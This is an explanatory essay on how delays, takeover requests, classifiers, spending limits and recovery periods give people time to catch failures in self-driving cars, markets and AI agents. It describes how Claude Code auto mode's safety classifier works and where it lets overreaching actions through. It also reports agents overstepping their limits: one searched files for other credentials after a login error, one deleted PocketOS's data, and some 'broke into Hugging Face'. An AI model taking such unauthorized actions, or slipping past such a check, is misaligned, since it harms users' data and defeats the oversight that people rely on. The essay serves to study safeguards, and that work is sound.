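5. Once it has stopped, it stays there until a person moves it.

A car with a severe failure can skip the wait and start stopping immediately.

The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties. The regulation originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, but the limit is now 130 km/h (81 mph). At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 meters in ten seconds and another 163 meters while braking at the normal limit, so it needs 19 seconds and more than half a kilometer to stop, unless it slows down while it waits for the driver. At 60 km/h, it needs 14 seconds and about 200 meters.

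Half a kilometer is too far to travel before responding to a sudden hazard, so the regulation requires the car to brake by itself, as hard as necessary, when a collision is imminent. The driver gets ten seconds only for problems that can wait that long.

The car also has to check that the driver is able to respond. It looks for at least two signs, such as blinking or a head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it warns the driver, and after 15 more seconds it issues a takeover request. It could begin stopping 10 seconds after that, or about 55 seconds after the driver fell asleep.

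#### Google's decision to abandon handovers

Google planned a car that would drive itself on highways and ask the driver to take over in difficult situations. When it filmed employees testing the technology in 2013, some napped, put on makeup or used their phones at up to 56 mph, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017).

John Krafcik, the head of Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, called the results "pretty scary". He said it was hard for people to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". A couple of days after the napping incident, the company decided to develop only cars that never needed a passenger to drive. Passengers in its later minivans had one button to start the ride and another to have the car pull over.

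The videos show that such behavior happened, but not how often. Waymo released them four years later, when it was promoting cars without handovers. Still, the finding fits the later research in which people looked away from the road for minutes at a time.

Waymo (2020) calls its cars' fallback a "minimal risk condition". According to DSHR's Blog, the cars' software identifies a safe place to stop and can request advice from remote staff. About 70 remote staff were on duty for about 2,000 cars, or one for every 29. The blog estimates that Tesla would need almost 2,000 staff to offer the same help to drivers who use its most advanced Level 2 system, even if those cars requested help no more often than Waymo's.

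One person can serve 29 cars because few cars need help at the same moment, and those that do can wait. If 1% of the 2,000 cars asked for help at once, the staff would have 20 requests. If a power failure turned off a city's traffic lights and 10% asked at once, the staff would have 200 requests, and most of those cars would have to wait.

#### Why stopping is usually, but not always, safe

Stopping a car removes its speed, the main source of danger, and gives people as long as they need to work out what went wrong. But other cars can hit a stopped car, as in both fatal BlueCruise crashes, where the Ford hit a car that had stopped in its lane. Under the United Nations regulation, a car should stop in the safest place it can reach, such as a hard shoulder. If it can't change lanes by itself, it stops where it is. Its hazard lights make it easier to see, but a driver looking at a phone may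 still hit it.

Stopping an AI agent is usually safer than stopping a car, because a half-written report can sit on a computer all weekend. But suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each one from the old database after copying it. If someone stops it after 6,000 records, staff using either database will find customers missing. It would be safer to keep all the old records until the agent has finished and someone has checked the copies. Software designers have to plan for safe stops, just as road engineers plan for hard shoulders.

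### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode gives people time by letting most of an agent's actions continue without human involvement and blocking those that seem dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how Claude Code selects which actions to check.

Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. Actions that the user has specifically allowed also run unchecked, but Claude Code ignores permissions broad enough to let the agent run any code. Edits to project files run unchecked too, because version control keeps earlier versions and a person can review the changes later. The classifier checks the remaining actions, including most shell commands and web requests.

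The classifier is an AI model that receives the user's messages and the agent's attempted actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those actions. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and neither can instructions hidden in a web page. A separate check looks for such instructions and warns the agent about them. But the classifier also has less information. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

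The classifier works in two stages. First it gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it processes the same information again, this time reasoning through the decision.

The second stage makes auto mode much less annoying but somewhat less safe. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, adding the second stage raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate with both stages could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

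#### What it blocks

The classifier has more than 20 default rules. They cover actions that permanently destroy data, send it outside the organization, weaken security, run code from untrusted sources, or bypass review of shared systems.

In an incident Anthropic adapted from its internal records, an agent hit a login error and started searching files for other credentials. Auto mode is designed to block that search. A check like this might have stopped the PocketOS agent, which found its token in a similar way.

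When the classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. The user would probably know immediately whether they had agreed to that, so a person can still improve the check. Outside testers have also found dangerous actions that auto mode let through.

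#### When control returns to the user

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If there is no interface for asking the user, Claude Code ends the process.

This resembles a Level 3 car's takeover request, with a stop if nobody is there to answer. But a car makes its request when it detects a problem, while Claude Code may make one only after several attempts. A single dangerous action that the classifier misses triggers no request. A user who gets a request may have been away for hours and, like Bainbridge's plant operators, need time to catch up.

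#### Where the saved time goes

Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou at Nuro built a similar tool. Vorwerck reports that the tool used a small model to approve the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person, who could then spend ten times as long on each.

But people may not use the time they save to review work. According to Anthropic, auto mode users at organizations that adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests. Colleagues usually review these proposed code changes, so they get more code to read even though the developer answers fewer prompts.

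### Whether auto mode prevents harm

Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. An AI model rated each harmful action from 0 to 10 for severity, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. The model also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

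Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that had a severity score of at least 7 and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The result is encouraging, and it agrees with the experiment in which 1,053 testers approved most dangerous commands. But users chose their own mode instead of being randomly assigned one, and they may have chosen manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic recommends manual approval for important changes to live systems, and some engineers use it that way. An agent has more chances to damage a live database when it is working on one, whoever approves its actions.

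The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the auto mode ones. At the rates Anthropic found, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would have a much lower rate of serious harm among flagged sessions but slightly more harmful sessions overall. Anthropic didn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so the real difference could be larger or smaller than it appears.

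A better test would randomly assign similar tasks to the two modes and count the harm in every session. It would be hard to run with real databases because researchers would have to let some of the harm happen.

### A five-second pause in the flash crash

Stock exchanges sometimes pause trading for everyone at once. On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered that same afternoon. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the SEC reported the official findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

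A fund manager was using an automated program to sell E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, which summarizes the regulators' findings, reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 in total, while those who wanted to increase theirs bought only about 50,000.

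At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, there was less pressure to sell and more interest in buying. Prices stabilized and began to rise, even though the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51.

Five seconds is far too short for most people to find out why a market is falling. The pause probably worked by interrupting a cycle in which falling prices led to more selling. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said participants could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and credited the pause with leading to the recovery. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and prices might have recovered anyway, but the timing supports its account.

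The pause didn't cover the shares of individual companies, which traded elsewhere, and a second crisis began in them at about 2:45. Pausing one of several connected agents has the same weakness, because the others can continue.

Regulators later chose longer and broader pauses. In June 2010, the SEC approved rules to halt trading in a stock across all US markets for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Five minutes gives a trader enough time to check for news about the company, but anyone who urgently needs to trade must also wait.

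CME also called for consistent rules on canceling trades at obviously wrong prices. Canceling a trade is a form of undo, but it can cause new problems. If someone sells shares and uses the money to buy others, canceling the sale leaves them holding both sets of shares and owing back the money from the sale.

### Delays, limits and backups for agents

Software companies already use several methods that could give people time to catch an agent's mistakes. Zhu and Cai list spending limits, checkpoints and recovery procedures among the controls developers build around a model. They recommend letting an agent do more only when evidence shows that people can detect its failures and recover from them safely.

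| Method | Time it buys | Cost | What it can't reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The length of each stage | Improvements arrive later | Harm to the first users |
| Delayed deletion | The recovery period, such as 48 hours | Storage, and data that stays longer than it should | Disruption while the data is missing |
| Spending limit | The limit divided by the rate of spending | Useful work stops on busy days | Money already spent |
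| Restorable backup | As long as the company keeps the backup | Storage, and loss of work done since the backup | Emails, payments and leaked data |

In a staged release, a company gives a change to a few customers before everyone else. Suppose it has 100,000 customers and starts with 1,000 of them for a day. If the change causes a problem for one customer in 500, about two of the first 1,000 will have it, and there is a 14% chance that none will. If it affects one in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the first 1,000 will have it. Staged release also delays urgent fixes. If the change closes a security hole, 99,000 customers remain exposed for another day.

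Delayed deletion works well for mistakes that people notice quickly. But it can conflict with privacy, since a customer who asks a company to delete their data may not want the company to keep it for another month. The delay also has to apply to every way of deleting data, and Railway's delay didn't when PocketOS lost its data.

The time a spending limit gives people depends on how fast the system loses money. With a limit of $500, an agent that wastes $2 a minute can run for just over four hours, while one that wastes $100 a second stops after five seconds. Unlike the other methods, the limit caps the loss even if nobody is watching. At Knight Capital's average rate of loss, a $10 million limit would have stopped its trading system after about a minute. But money is a poor measure of some harms, since an agent can email a patient's records to a stranger for less than a cent.

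A backup can protect against mistakes that nobody notices for months, but restoring it may erase good work along with the bad. If a company backs up its data at midnight and an agent corrupts it at 5 p.m., restoring the backup also removes 17 hours of orders. The backup must also be stored where the agent can't delete it, unlike PocketOS's ordinary backups.

### When someone must notice a deletion

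Suppose an agent removes duplicate customer records for a company. At 2 p.m. on Tuesday, it writes in its log that it will delete 400 records, which it has wrongly identified as duplicates. It deletes them 20 seconds later.

If deletions are permanent, someone has to stop the agent within those 20 seconds. A person who needs 15 seconds to understand the log and 2 seconds to press the stop button must start reading within 3 seconds, which in practice means watching the log constantly.

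Now suppose the company can recover deleted records for 24 hours. An employee needs half an hour to work out what happened and an hour to restore the records, so they must notice the mistake within 22.5 hours of the deletion, or by 12:30 p.m. on Wednesday.

That sounds easy, but it depends on when someone looks. If an employee checks the deletions at 9 a.m. every workday and always spots a mistake, the results are as follows:

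| Time of deletion | Next check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 2 p.m. | 19 hours later | Restored with 3.5 hours to spare |
| Tuesday, 9:30 a.m. | 23.5 hours later | Too late by an hour |
| Friday, 2 p.m. | 67 hours later | Lost on Saturday afternoon |

If mistakes are equally likely at any hour of the week, the employee will be in time for only about two-thirds of them. To be in time for all of them, the company needs:

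*recovery period > longest gap between checks + time to respond*

The gap over an ordinary weekend is 72 hours, so the recovery period must be longer than 73.5 hours. A week would also cover most holiday weekends.

A longer period also gives people more chances to notice a mistake. Suppose each check has a 10% chance of catching it. A 24-hour period allows at most one check, while a 30-day period allows about 21, which together have an 89% chance of catching the mistake if the checks are independent.

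The company could instead keep the 24-hour period and send someone an alert whenever the agent deletes more than 50 records at once. Like a takeover request, the alert would signal when a person needs to look. It would need to reach someone on Saturdays. The company would also have to choose the threshold carefully, because employees will learn to ignore the alert if the agent often deletes 60 real duplicates at once.

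The company can't undo everything during the recovery period. If the agent also emails the 400 customers to say that their accounts have closed, the company can restore the accounts and apologize, but some customers may already have switched to another company.

### A waiting period for new AI models

Some people want similar delays in AI development itself. AI companies use their models to help build better ones, and this could eventually happen too fast for people to understand. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws to slow this down.

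Under one proposal, a company would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei considers stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic will try a shorter wait of 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

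The main objection is that a company can keep working with its previous model during the wait. Suppose a new model would make research 1.5 times as fast as the old one does. In a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so it loses only 20 days. More generally, if the new model makes research *s* times as fast:

*delay from each wait = length of the wait × (1 − 1/s)*

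This simple formula leaves out how the delays add up over several AI models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a detailed model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by about five weeks. They note that Amodei had earlier written about the benefits of gaining "even an extra year or two".

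Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He supports the idea but wants a longer wait. These estimates come from the same group's modeling, so they don't independently confirm each other, and Lifland describes his own as highly uncertain.

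Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher, comparing AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 85.

Others object to the legislation as a whole. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let companies shape rules to their own advantage, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of reporting by Axios. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks argued in September for relying on product liability instead of an approval system. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but courts usually apply it after the harm has happened.

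The objection about the previous model is strong if the aim is to postpone superintelligence by years, but weaker if the aim is to examine each model before it helps build the next. A legally required 60-day wait gives testers 60 days to do that, even if it delays later models by only 20 days. But if a company finished a new model every 30 days, its testers would always have two to examine at once and might not be able to give each the full 60 days.

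### Delays that nobody uses

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". A skeptic could say that people often don't. If nobody looks at deleted records during a 24-hour recovery period, the period only delays their permanent deletion by a day. OpenAI had weeks of warning before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the driver in San Antonio had several seconds more than he needed.

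The objection holds for delays that depend entirely on a reviewer. The chance of preventing harm is then roughly the chance that someone looks in time, times the chance that they recognize the problem, times the chance that they can still fix it. If no one is going to look, a longer delay doesn't help.

Claude Code's auto mode has this weakness for edits within a project. It doesn't check them because a person can review them later, but engineers whose agents write more than they could read in a week won't review them all. Version control still helps if the program breaks and someone looks for the cause, but not if nobody notices the fault.

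But a delay can be useful even if no reviewer is on duty. The rental businesses that used PocketOS noticed that their bookings were missing without reading a log. With a recovery period, customers' complaints can reveal a mistake while the company can still fix it. This works best when the mistake has an obvious effect before it becomes permanent. If an agent deletes old tax records, people might not notice for years.

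Automatic systems can use a delay too. A program could compare the day's deletions with a normal day's and block any that look unusual until a person approves them. In the flash crash, traders and their software used a five-second pause that would have been too short to help a human reviewer.

An undo button could also make people less careful. A developer who knows that the company can restore deleted files for 30 days may approve deletions more quickly, expecting someone to catch any mistakes later. That may be a sensible way to save time if someone is responsible for checking, but not if everyone assumes that somebody else is.

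A company can test whether its staff use the time a delay gives them. It could have an agent delete a few fake customer records each month, without telling the staff who check deletions, and count how many they restore before the recovery period ends. If they restore two out of ten, giving someone an hour each morning to check deletions may help more than doubling the recovery period.
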